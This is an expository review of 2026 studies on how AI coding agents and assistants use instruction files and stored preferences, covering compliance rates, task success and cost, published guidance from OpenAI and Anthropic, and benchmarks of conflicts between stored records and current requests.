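A made-up comment is also an unusual instruction. The best-known evidence on ordinary ones comes from *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the tools agents used while fixing bugs and adding features. Agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages and runs Python code, 1.6 times per task on average when the instruction file named it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. Part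 of this gap may come from differences between projects, since a team that mentions uv has probably set up its project for it. But agents also used such tools more on the same tasks with a file than without one.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real work rather than running an experiment, matching 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 repositories. A language model wrote a script to check each instruction that could leave a trace in the changed files. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions divided sharply into those that agents followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. The average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to whether agents will follow a particular instruction.

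Some of that division may come from the scripts that checked compliance. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it handled at least two of ten invented examples correctly and agreed well enough with another script, so a few instructions may look ignored because the script failed to detect compliance. There are also no versions of these commits made without the file for comparison. If a file requires four-space indentation and the agent uses it, it's unclear whether the agent would have done so anyway.

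### Whether files help agents finish tasks

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest direct test of whether instruction files help. Few projects in popular benchmarks have these files, so the team built a set of 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python repositories whose developers had written one. They also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real issues from popular Python projects, none of which had an instruction file.

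They ran four combinations of agent and model on every task, once with no instruction file and once with a file the agent generated using its own recommended command. On the 138 new tasks, they also ran each agent with the developers' file. An agent succeeded if its change passed all the tests for the task. The table gives the success rates on the 138 tasks, each with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

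| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, generated files lowered success by 2 percentage points on these tasks and by 0.5 on SWE-bench Lite, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4. None of these changes was statistically significant. If the developers' files made no difference, a gap as large as 2.4 points would still occur about one time in five. Success was about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones, a gap that chance would produce about 4 times in 100. This suggests that the developers' files work better than generated ones, but it was one of four comparisons, and each agent attempted each task only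 once.

The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by up to 19 percent. The agents ran more tests, searched more files and took more steps, largely because they were following the instructions. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per new task fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success.

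Many instruction files also contain an overview of the repository, but the overviews didn't help agents find the right code faster. Agents with an instruction file took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more, partly because it kept searching for and rereading an instruction file that was already in its context window.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories and reran three of the four agents. Generated files then raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file mostly repeats what an agent can find in the README and the docs folder, so it helps when those are missing. A small project with hardly any documentation might therefore benefit from a generated file, even if a well-documented project would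 not.

Gloaguen and colleagues have revised their paper, but some later accounts repeat the more negative conclusion of an earlier version. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) describes them as finding that instruction files "generally reduced task success rates", and McMillan gives a similar summary. The current figures show no reliable effect in either direction, so they don't support that conclusion, and the small average change from developer-written files is positive.

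Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models and a different design. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent did every task three times with no file, three times with the whole AGENTS.md in its prompt and three times with a set of topic pages that it could open when needed. (For two of the repositories, those pages held far more text than the AGENTS.md did.)

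Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs without the file, 55.6 percent with it, and 55.6 percent with the topic pages. Codex passed 58.8, 56.9, and 52.9 percent in the same three conditions. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to show that files have no effect. Khatri estimated by simulation that it would have missed even a true effect of 30 percentage points almost half the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

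The failures are more informative than the averages. Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests. In one, the task was to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. In another, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check wrongly. A general instruction file would not have supplied the missing skill. But the four failures Khatri describes come from two repositories, and a project with an undocumented build procedure might produce quite different failures.

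### Why one study found that files save time

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that Codex worked faster when a project had an AGENTS.md file. They took 124 small pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 10 repositories, restored each repository to its state before the change, and had Codex attempt the change with and without the file. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.64 percent, from 99 to 70 seconds. Median output tokens fell by 16.58 percent, while median input tokens rose by about 3 percent.

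Lulla and colleagues didn't measure whether the changes were correct. They inspected a sample of 50 tasks to confirm that the agent had produced a plausible change and not an empty or random one. A faster run could therefore have been more efficient, or it could have left something out. The result is compatible with the finding that files don't raise success rates, because the study didn't test success rates. It is harder to reconcile with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found.

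Khatri suggests that the two teams may have disagreed because they used different families of agent, since a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or impossible for another. In Khatri's experiment, six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were borderline for only one of them. But Khatri describes the agents in the Gloaguen study as members of the Claude family, and only one of the four was. Another was Codex with GPT-5.2, and Lulla and colleagues used Codex with a coding version of GPT-5.2. Even with nearly the same agent, one team found higher costs and the other found shorter runs.

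The results may disagree partly because the teams measured different things. Cost in dollars includes input tokens, and the instruction file adds to the input at every step, so an agent could write less and still cost more. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because in the Gloaguen study GPT-5.2 also used 20 percent more reasoning tokens (text a model produces while working out what to do) when it had the developers' files.

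The two studies also used different tasks. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, while the changes behind the Gloaguen study's tasks averaged 119 lines and ran to almost 2,000. Lulla and colleagues also kept only repositories whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, structure and a project description. They suspect that such a file reduces how much the agent has to explore, although the repository overviews in the Gloaguen study had no such effect.

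The effect of an instruction file probably depends largely on what it contains. One of Khatri's repositories, a compiler called opshin, has an AGENTS.md with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average run was about 23 percent shorter with the file. This result is exploratory and comes from a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. Still, it shows how following a file can save time in one project and add time in another, since an instruction to run all tests after every change will slow an agent down, while an instruction not to run the full suite will speed it up. The average over several repositories would then depend on which instructions their files contain. This remains a conjecture, because nobody has yet run both teams' measurements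 on the same tasks.

### Whether the content of the rules matters

One study, *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did find that instruction files raise success rates, but the files' content seemed to have little to do with it. The researchers collected 679 instruction files from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. The main comparisons used only 58 tasks, each of which the agent had solved once or twice in three attempts without any rules.

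The agent solved 50.0 percent of these tasks with no rules, 63.8 percent with rules the researchers chose carefully, and also 63.8 percent with rules from files picked at random. Rules written for the wrong kind of software did slightly better than rules for the right kind (58.6 against 56.9 percent). Zhang and colleagues suggest that any set of instructions prompts the agent to work more carefully.

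The gain is doubtful. No single set of rules was significantly better than no rules. The researchers point out that all seven sets beat the baseline, which would be unlikely if the rules had no effect and the comparisons were independent. But they compared all seven with the same baseline run, so one unlucky run could have made every set look good. In their second experiment, the agent solved 60.3 percent of the same 58 tasks with no rules. The baseline differed by 10 points between the two experiments, nearly as much as the largest supposed gain from rules.

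The paper's title comes from another experiment, in which the researchers removed 18 rules one at a time and reran 35 tasks. Removing any of three rules lowered success by more than 5 points, and all three were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Removing any of four others raised success by more than 5 points, and all four were positive instructions, including one to follow the project's code style. The remaining 11 made little difference. The researchers call this pattern suggestive. Only the refactoring rule had a statistically significant effect individually, and that result wouldn't survive a correction for testing 18 rules. The pattern also disappears if one counts only changes of more than 10 points.

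Even if this result held up, it wouldn't justify deleting a team's style rules. Zhang and colleagues concentrated on general rules that could apply to any repository and set aside the project-specific ones, which made up 65 percent of their collection. They also judged style rules by whether the code passed its tests, not whether it followed the team's style.

### Why passing tests are a poor measure

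Test scores may not reflect the benefit of an instruction file, because tests check what a program does and most conventions concern how the code is written. Suppose a test for the inventory program creates an item with two units left and checks that the program flags it as low in stock. The test passes whether the agent reports the warning through `print()` or `logging`, so the score stays the same even if the instruction file made the agent use the one the team wanted.

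Benchmark designers deliberately write tests whose results don't depend on such choices. Gloaguen and colleagues wanted their tests to accept any correct solution, so they edited the tests for 25 of their 138 tasks to remove overly specific requirements, such as the exact wording of an error message. This makes the benchmark fairer, since an agent can't guess the wording, but it also means that a file specifying how to word error messages could not improve the score.

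A file can raise the success rate only if it helps the agent produce working code, for instance by naming a build command the agent wouldn't otherwise find. A file that contains only conventions should leave the rate about the same, even if the agent follows every line. The null results are therefore good evidence against writing files to make agents more capable, but hardly any evidence about files written to record what a team wants. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves conclude that files are useful for specifying unusual coding practices.

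In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) measured both things at once. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, contains 823 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects, each with a small program that checks whether an agent has followed it. In one example, an agent fixed a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, and its change passed every test. But it used `assertTrue` in a test where Django's guidelines require `assertIs`, a violation the test suite could not detect.

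Four models, each in two harnesses, attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the first condition, the agent received the web addresses of the project's guidelines and an instruction to consult them. Depending on the model and harness, agents solved 74.6 to 94.4 percent of the tasks but complied with only 51.8 to 63.8 percent of the rules that applied. In 71 percent of runs, the agent never tried to open the guidelines.

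In the second condition, the researchers put the rules in a single local file and told the agent to read it. Average compliance rose by almost 9 percentage points in both harnesses, while the share of tasks solved fell by less than one point. The test results alone would not have shown that the file changed the agent's behavior.

The gains were largest for rules an agent could hardly guess. The table shows average compliance across the four models in OpenHands, one of the two harnesses.

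| Type of rule | With links to the guidelines | With the rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Descriptions of changes and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Use of AI in contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests and test style | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
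| Specialised changes | 72.8% | 69.3% |

Agents already followed most rules about programming style, probably because those rules describe how most good code looks. Commit messages are different because projects make opposite choices about them, as they do about crediting AI tools. For example, Django requires an issue number in the message, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one.

Agents didn't always follow the rules, even when they had them in a local file. They complied with fewer than a third of the rules on the use of AI, often by failing to disclose that an AI had helped. These figures are approximate. Two reviewers accepted 87 percent of a sample of the programs that checked compliance, and Dang and colleagues say that 64 percent of all the checks only approximate the rule they test. The agents also had to open the file themselves, so the rules reached them as tool output.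 Agents might comply more often if the harness loaded the instruction file at launch, but SWE-CC didn't test that.

A compliance score can also mislead because it rewards an agent for following rules the team no longer wants. Xu and Wu tested one such case, in which an agent that obeys an outdated line about `print()` gets a perfect compliance score but gives the team the wrong code.

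## How should a record be weighed against what the user asks now?

Even an up-to-date record can be wrong for a particular task. A user who has stored the instruction "write in British English" may want American spelling in one letter. If she says so, few people would want the assistant to follow the stored instruction. The choice is harder when she says nothing about spelling or gives only an indirect clue, such as the reader's nationality.

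### What the published guidance says

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the most detailed published rules, and it ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, messages from the developer who built the application, and the user's messages. Guidelines come last, and are default behaviours that a user can override merely by implication. When two messages have equal rank, the later one supersedes the earlier if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant by changing the context.

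Codex loads an instruction file as a user message, so by these rules the file has the same rank as the request, and the request overrides it if the two conflict. An instruction in the developer's message, by contrast, limits what the user can have. If a firm builds a letter-writing tool and requires British English in that message, an employee who asks for American spelling should still get British spelling, even though the firm's requirement isn't evidence of what she wants.

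OpenAI also says that when a request is unclear, the model should use context, background knowledge and the user's history to infer the intent behind the wording. If the intent is still unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate, but avoid trivial ones. It should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

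OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version's section "Consider context carefully" explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

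Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as described in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a model should weigh the usefulness of a remembered detail against the risk that it is stale, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. A request made in one setting doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says it should. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes, and researchers have separately measured what models do when remembered context conflicts with a current request.

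In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the user's. A model can make the first mistake with a record by ignoring a stored preference that the user took for granted, and the second by using a stored preference to reinterpret a plain request.

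Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is less rule-bound. Anthropic wants Claude's helpfulness to reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions, not "naive instruction-following". It generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. It accepts that judgment is less predictable, and thinks clear rules make most sense where, for example, errors would be severe. This general preference doesn't set a fixed priority between a stored record and a current request, so a user couldn't tell from it whether Claude would write to an American client in British spelling.

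Under the much shorter rule on the AGENTS.md website, explicit chat prompts override everything in the files. An agent following this rule would use `print()` if a developer typed "use `print()` here" in a project whose file requires `logging`. The rule leaves unclear what the agent should do when the prompt only hints at an exception.

OpenAI's newest examples don't help much with hints either. Mowshowitz objects that many of them have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. In one, a user who once told the model she was pregnant asks for an email to her colleagues. The model must not reveal the pregnancy, and hardly anyone would disagree. The spelling of a letter to an American client would be a harder case, because reasonable people could disagree about it.

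### Why the request usually prevails

The user's current request is the newest evidence of what she wants. If she has changed her mind since she stored the record, the request should reflect that.

But a new message can contain old words. Suppose the inventory team switched from `print()` to `logging` last month and updated its project file. The developer now pastes in a customer's complaint from last year, "It should print a warning when stock is low", and asks the agent to deal with it. The message is newer than the record, but the complaint is older, and the customer meant "print" in its everyday sense. The agent should use `logging`, and the customer will still get a warning. (A request can also take for granted a fact that is no longer true, which is a separate problem.)

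The request is usually more specific than the record, too. "Write in British English" applies to everything the user will ever ask for, and she can't have thought about every letter when she stored it. When she says "Use American spelling in this letter", she has that letter in mind.

Sometimes the record is more specific than the request. A developer tells an agent to delete the files the project doesn't need, and the project file contains the line "Keep everything in `exports/`, the accountant collects it each month". Those files may well look unnecessary to anyone who doesn't know about the accountant. The agent should leave the folder alone and tell her so. If she had named `exports/` in her request, the agent would have good reason to think she wanted it gone. It should still ask once, because she may have forgotten the accountant and the files may be impossible to recover.

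The request also has an advantage over the record because the user made it with this task in mind. She knows who will read the letter and what she hopes to achieve, information the model may lack. This argument fails when she stored a line to restrain her own later requests, because she wrote it with those requests in mind.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example from the new Spec. A user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks it to order a molten chocolate cake. The model should ask one simple question, which gives the user a moment to reconsider, and place the order if the user confirms. The stored request doesn't entitle it to refuse. If the same user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should ask nothing, presumably because that isn't the kind of order the user was worried about.

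### What the record has in its favour

A stored line may reflect more thought than a request that took ten seconds to type, but the user may have been thinking about a different kind of task. Suppose a manager who reads most answers on her phone gets tired of long ones and stores "never more than one paragraph". A month later she asks for a briefing that her board will discuss for an hour. She chose the limit carefully for quick answers, without considering board papers, so a one-paragraph briefing would probably be useless to her.

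A project file may also record what a whole team wants, while the request comes from one person. If a developer asks for `print()` in a change she will submit to the shared codebase, the agent should use it but tell her that the file requires `logging`, because her colleagues may reject the change. If she wants a temporary `print()` call to find a bug, the team's convention hardly matters and a reminder would be a nuisance.

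The best argument for relying on the record is that users leave out of their requests what they take for granted. A user stores "write in British English" so that she won't have to repeat it. Clubic gives an example from the Spec in which a user asks for a three-to-five-year marketing plan. The model should take the names of the group's three restaurants from earlier conversations instead of asking which company the user means.

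People sometimes leave something out of a request because they don't want it done. Suppose a user with a stored preference for British spelling pastes in a paragraph by an American colleague and types "fix the typos". "Color" isn't a typo in that paragraph. If the assistant changed it to "colour", it would be altering correct text written by someone else, and the user might not notice before sending the paragraph back.

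### Filling a gap and narrowing a request

A record fills a gap when it settles a choice the request left open without removing anything the user asked for. If it does remove something, it narrows the request.

For example, suppose an assistant remembers that a user is vegetarian, and she asks where she could take seven colleagues to dinner. Checking that each restaurant has good vegetarian dishes accounts for a need she didn't mention. Listing only vegetarian restaurants narrows her request, since her colleagues may eat meat and she didn't ask to exclude other restaurants.

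Using a record to narrow an answer is riskier than using it to set the style, because narrowing is harder to see. A user will notice British spelling in the first few lines of a text and can ask for it to be changed, but she won't notice that a restaurant is missing from a list. Arguments can be left out in the same way. According to Clubic, OpenAI wants users who have described themselves as committed Democrats to get both sides' arguments about a US Supreme Court decision, unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view. If a model left out one side, the user might never find out.

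Some records are useful only if they affect the substance of an answer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes someone who wants help comparing job offers and has previously said that predictable hours matter to them. The model may use that priority if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. It could put the job with regular hours first and explain why, while keeping the better-paid job in the comparison. A person who has since decided that money matters more would then see both the assumption and the alternative.

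An assistant can usually use a record to fill a gap in a request without comment, but it should say so when the record changes which options it recommends. It should remove options only if the user has asked for that or the record gives a serious reason. For example, a recorded nut allergy is a serious reason when someone asks for a recipe, because ignoring it could put them in hospital.

### When to ask

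Questions take up the user's time, and OpenAI warns that if an assistant keeps asking for confirmation of trivial actions, users may get into the habit of approving everything. They might then approve a dangerous action just as quickly.

A rough calculation can help an assistant choose between acting silently, acting and mentioning its assumption, and asking first. The times here are assumptions. Answering a question takes the user 30 seconds, and reading a short mention of an assumption takes 3. If she sees that the assumption is wrong, correcting the draft takes another 20. A wrong assumption that the assistant doesn't mention takes up 60 seconds of her time in a blog post, which she will reread anyway, and 300 in a letter, where she may have to write again to explain.

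| Task, following the British English line | Chance that British spelling is wrong | Act silently | Act and mention it | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blog post, no spelling stated | 0.02 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 30 |
| A draft letter to an American client | 0.4 | 120 | 11 | 30 |
| The same letter, which the agent will send without review | 0.4 | 120 | 123 | 30 |

For the draft letter, acting silently loses an expected 0.4 × 300 = 120 seconds. Mentioning the assumption loses 3 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 seconds, which is less than either acting silently or asking first. If the agent sends the letter itself, the chance of a wrong guess is the same, but the user learns of the assumption too late to correct it quickly. Acting and mentioning the assumption then loses 3 + 0.4 × 300 = 123 seconds, and asking first loses the least time.

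When the possible loss is large, even a small chance of error justifies asking the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, which Cornelißen and Clubic both describe, a user has authorised an agent to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. An invoice arrives with different bank details. The permission seems to cover it, but the user may not have been thinking of changed details when they gave it. Such a change can also be a sign of fraud, so the agent should ask before it pays.

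An assistant can also combine several uncertain points in one question. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. Before spending anything, the assistant lists the dates, hotel area and budget limit, says it assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks whether to go ahead. The user can correct any of these in one reply.

### One stored line and four requests

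Suppose the user typed "write in British English" into her custom instructions herself, and gave no reason.

She asks for a blog post about a new range of paints and doesn't mention spelling. The record is good evidence of what she wants, and nothing in the request counts against it. The only alternative is the model's default spelling, which isn't evidence about her. The assistant should write "colour" without asking or commenting on it. If she also wants the post as a web page, the instruction that sets the text's colour must still be spelled `color`, or the browser will ignore it. Quotations and the names of organisations also keep their own spelling, and the record doesn't need to change.

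She then asks for the same post in American spelling. This request is explicit and more recent than the record, so the assistant should follow it without asking whether she is sure. It is less clear how much of her recorded preference for British English still applies, because British English also includes vocabulary and date formats. If the assistant changed only the spelling, the post could have "color" in one sentence and "fortnight" in the next. She probably has American readers in mind, so the assistant could use American vocabulary too and briefly tell her that it did. It could also write out the month in dates, since 4/5 means 4 May in Britain and April 5 in the United States.

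It would be worth asking her only if her request looked like a slip and the result would be hard to undo, for instance if she were about to print thousands of copies of a leaflet for British schools. The record should stay as it is, because she asked for an exception in one post and didn't say that her general preference had changed.

The third request is for a letter to a client in Chicago, again with no mention of spelling. American spelling might seem more considerate towards the reader, but a British firm may prefer to use its own spelling wherever its clients live. It would help a lot to know why the user stored the line. It probably applies to this letter if British English is the firm's house style, but it may not if she just finds American spelling distracting to read. Earlier letters to the same client would be even better evidence, because they show what she chose in this situation.

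Without any of that, the assistant should follow the record and add a short note, such as "I've used British spelling, but I can change it for an American reader". The user has told the assistant that she wants British English, whereas the assistant is only inferring that she would want American spelling for this client. Under OpenAI's rule, an inferred preference must not override an explicit instruction, so the record takes priority. If the assistant had only inferred her preference for British English from the way she types, both preferences would be inferences and the rule wouldn't decide between them. The client's nationality might then be the better guide.

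The assistant should ask which spelling to use before writing if it will send the letter itself, or if the user wants the same text sent to two hundred American clients. Her answer should change the record only if she makes it general, for example by saying "Always use American spelling for clients in the US" rather than just "American, please" for this letter. The assistant should then store the new standing preference as an exception to the old one, not a replacement for it.

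In the fourth case, she says "use American spelling for this one" and gets her letter. The words "for this one" limit the exception to the letter. If her next message is "add a paragraph about delivery times", she is still working on the letter, so the paragraph should be in American spelling. If she asks instead for a note to her colleagues in Leeds, the assistant should go back to British English without asking her.

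A product description requested in the same conversation is a harder case, because it could be for the American client or for the firm's own website. OpenAI says a model that can't tell whether a user has changed the subject should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, considering cues such as the time between messages. That favours American spelling if she asks for the description straight afterwards and it seems to be for the same client. If she comes back the next day, the exception has probably ended. In either case, the assistant can mention which spelling it used, as long as she will see the text before anyone else does.

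An assistant can follow both the advice to keep the earlier context in mind and OpenAI's newer rule against turning a single request into a lasting preference. It can apply the exception for the rest of a conversation without storing it for later ones. If it stored "prefers American spelling" after the letter, it might wrongly use American spelling in her next blog post.

Repeated exceptions are better evidence that the record needs to change, but they don't always show that she has abandoned the preference. If she has asked for American spelling in three letters, all to American clients, and kept British spelling in her other texts, she still seems to prefer British spelling in general. The assistant could suggest adding an exception for American clients. If she has asked for American spelling in three unrelated texts for different readers, she may no longer want British spelling as the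 default, and the assistant should ask her.

She can also settle the matter by saying "from now on, use American spelling". The assistant should then replace the stored line if it can, or tell her where to edit it. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI also says a model must not claim to have saved or deleted something unless it knows it has. An assistant that can't check should tell her so. Otherwise, she may believe the old line is gone and be surprised by British spelling in her next conversation.

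## What do models do when a request and a record disagree?

Under OpenAI's published rules and the rule on the AGENTS.md website, an explicit request overrides a stored line that contradicts it. Coding agents mostly followed the request in one recent experiment, but in another they followed the project file about as often as the request. In tests where stored preferences didn't suit the task, chat assistants often applied them anyway.

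### A typed request against a project file

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OCTOBENCH*, tested coding agents on 217 tasks whose instructions never contradict each other. They also built a separate set of 32 tasks with exactly one contradiction each. For each of these, annotators wrote incompatible requirements into two of three sources (the system prompt, the user's request and the project file) and kept the rest of the task as consistent as possible. For instance, if a project file required `logging` and the user asked for `print()`, the agent's code would show which it had followed. A language model read the transcript of each run and judged which source the agent had followed.

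The table shows the results for tasks in which the request conflicts with the project file. The last column instead shows the share of the 217 ordinary tasks in which the agent met every requirement on its checklist.

| Model | Followed the request | Followed the project file | Met every requirement in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 9.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
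| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 14.7% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 86.4% | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 82.6% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.8% | 18.2% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 18.2% |

On average, the models followed the request 82 percent of the time. The two that did best on the ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1, were also the most likely to follow the file over the user's request, and the two that did worst were the least likely. Perhaps a model that follows standing rules more reliably is also less likely to set one aside when asked, but with only eight models the pattern could be a coincidence.

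The percentages are consistent with about eight tasks of this kind, each run three times per model. If a model made the opposite choice on one task in all three runs, its score would move by about 12 points. The 29-point gap between the highest and lowest scores could therefore come from two or three tasks, which is too few to rank the models. The results are some evidence that agents usually put the request first, since every model did so in at least two thirds of its runs. But all eight models faced the same few tasks, and results might differ on others.

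When the system prompt and the user's request conflict, which one a model follows can depend on what the instruction is about, not only on where it comes from. When the system prompt banned emoji and the user pleaded for them, three models always obeyed the ban and two never did. When the system prompt forbade `git reset --hard`, a command that can permanently discard a developer's changes, and the user asked for it, six of the eight models never ran it. MiniMax-M2.1 was one of those six, although it had broken the emoji ban every time.

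*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) compared more sources and controlled for the content of the instructions. In the main part of the study, 12 models worked through 60 coding tasks, each with several rounds of requests. The researchers distributed rules among the system prompt, the project file, the user's request, tool descriptions and descriptions of skills (reusable procedures that an agent can load), then scored each rule separately.

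Agents followed 72.1 to 85.9 percent of the rules, depending on the model. The researchers reran tasks with the rule removed to see which rules agents would have followed anyway. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that went against its usual behaviour than it did overall.

An agent's usual behaviour can distort a conflict test, too. Suppose an agent uses `logging` by habit, the request asks for `logging` and the project file requires `print()`. The agent will appear to favour the request even if it ignores both sources. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a separate pilot in which they swapped the two rules in about half the runs, so that each rule appeared in both places. The pilot used four pairs of contradictory style rules and nine older models. Simple programs scored the runs, which avoided a weakness of the main study, where a language model contributed to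 87 percent of the verdicts and a second model often disagreed with it.

Of the pilot's 916 runs, 889 had a clear winner. The system prompt, the project file and the user's request tied for first, with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions averaged 3.78 and skill descriptions 4.56.

The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each source a strength *s*, and the chance that source A beats source B is

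1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The estimated strengths were 0.65 for the project file, 0.60 for the request, 0.57 for the system prompt, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. These estimates imply that agents would follow the request over the project file about 49 percent of the time, and the project file over a skill description about 87 percent of the time. Yet in the main study, agents followed rules in skill descriptions almost as often as rules in project files (78.6 against 79.1 percent). How often agents follow a source when nothing contradicts it therefore does not reliably predict whether they will follow it in a conflict.

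The pilot is also small. The overall order held up in 97 percent of statistical resamples, but only six of the nine models showed exactly that order. Huang and colleagues regard the order as a tendency across models and say the data can't separate the three leading sources.

It isn't clear why models followed the request far more often than the file in one experiment and about equally often in the other. Ding and colleagues don't report swapping the two requirements, so their requests may have happened to ask for what the models would have done anyway. The experiments also used different models and instructions. They appear to be the only 2026 experiments that directly set a typed request against a project file, and neither team set out to test whether the request's wording matters. A developer who types "I know the file requires `logging`, but use `print()` here" clearly wants an exception,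 and agents might follow her more reliably than these figures suggest.

### A stored preference that doesn't suit the task

An assistant can ignore a stored preference that applies, or apply one that doesn't. A test has to measure both errors, because an assistant that never used its memory would pass a test that only checked for misapplied preferences.

Sometimes the preference has nothing to do with the request. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user who refuses to see tribute bands asks for help choosing a restaurant for their parents' anniversary. The assistant recommends one and compares the choice to the user's "original-artists-only rule for concerts". *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this error with questions unrelated to anything the assistant remembers about the user, so any personal reference in the answer is a mistake.

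A preference can also be relevant to the kind of task but wrong for the occasion. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had models write formal messages, such as a loan application to a bank, on behalf of ten invented users. Each user's memory contained about 150 facts and five style preferences, such as a humorous tone, bold formatting or the nickname "Rambo". Three annotators decided which preferences suited each message, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed.

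The table shows how often four large models made each error, first with an ordinary memory prompt and then with an added instruction to use suitable preferences and leave out unsuitable ones.

| Model | Ignored a suitable preference | Applied an unsuitable one | Ignored, with the instruction | Misapplied, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 41% | 13% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 53% | 15% | 14% |
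| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12% | 61% | 15% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11% | 86% | 15% | 13% |

With the ordinary prompt, all four models applied unsuitable preferences far more often than they ignored suitable ones. On average, 3.3 preferences were unsuitable for a given message, and GPT-5.2 applied about 1.4 of them while Gemini 3 Pro applied about 2.9. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, applied only 38 percent of the unsuitable preferences, but it also ignored half of the suitable ones, so it used its stored preferences less and selected them no better.

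These cases were designed to be easy, since hardly anyone would want jokes in a letter to the tax office. Many of the preferences were also about how the assistant should talk to the user, but the models applied them to messages the user would send to someone else.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on less obvious cases. It used 1,227 pairs of situations. The user has the same preference and makes the same request in both situations, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. The user has plenty of credit on a wristband in the first situation, but only enough for the self-service urn in the second.

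The models did each task in two ways. They chose from four prepared replies, and separately they wrote their own.

| Model | Choosing: ignored a preference that applied | Choosing: applied one that didn't | Writing: used it in both situations | Writing: right in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% | 11.5% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
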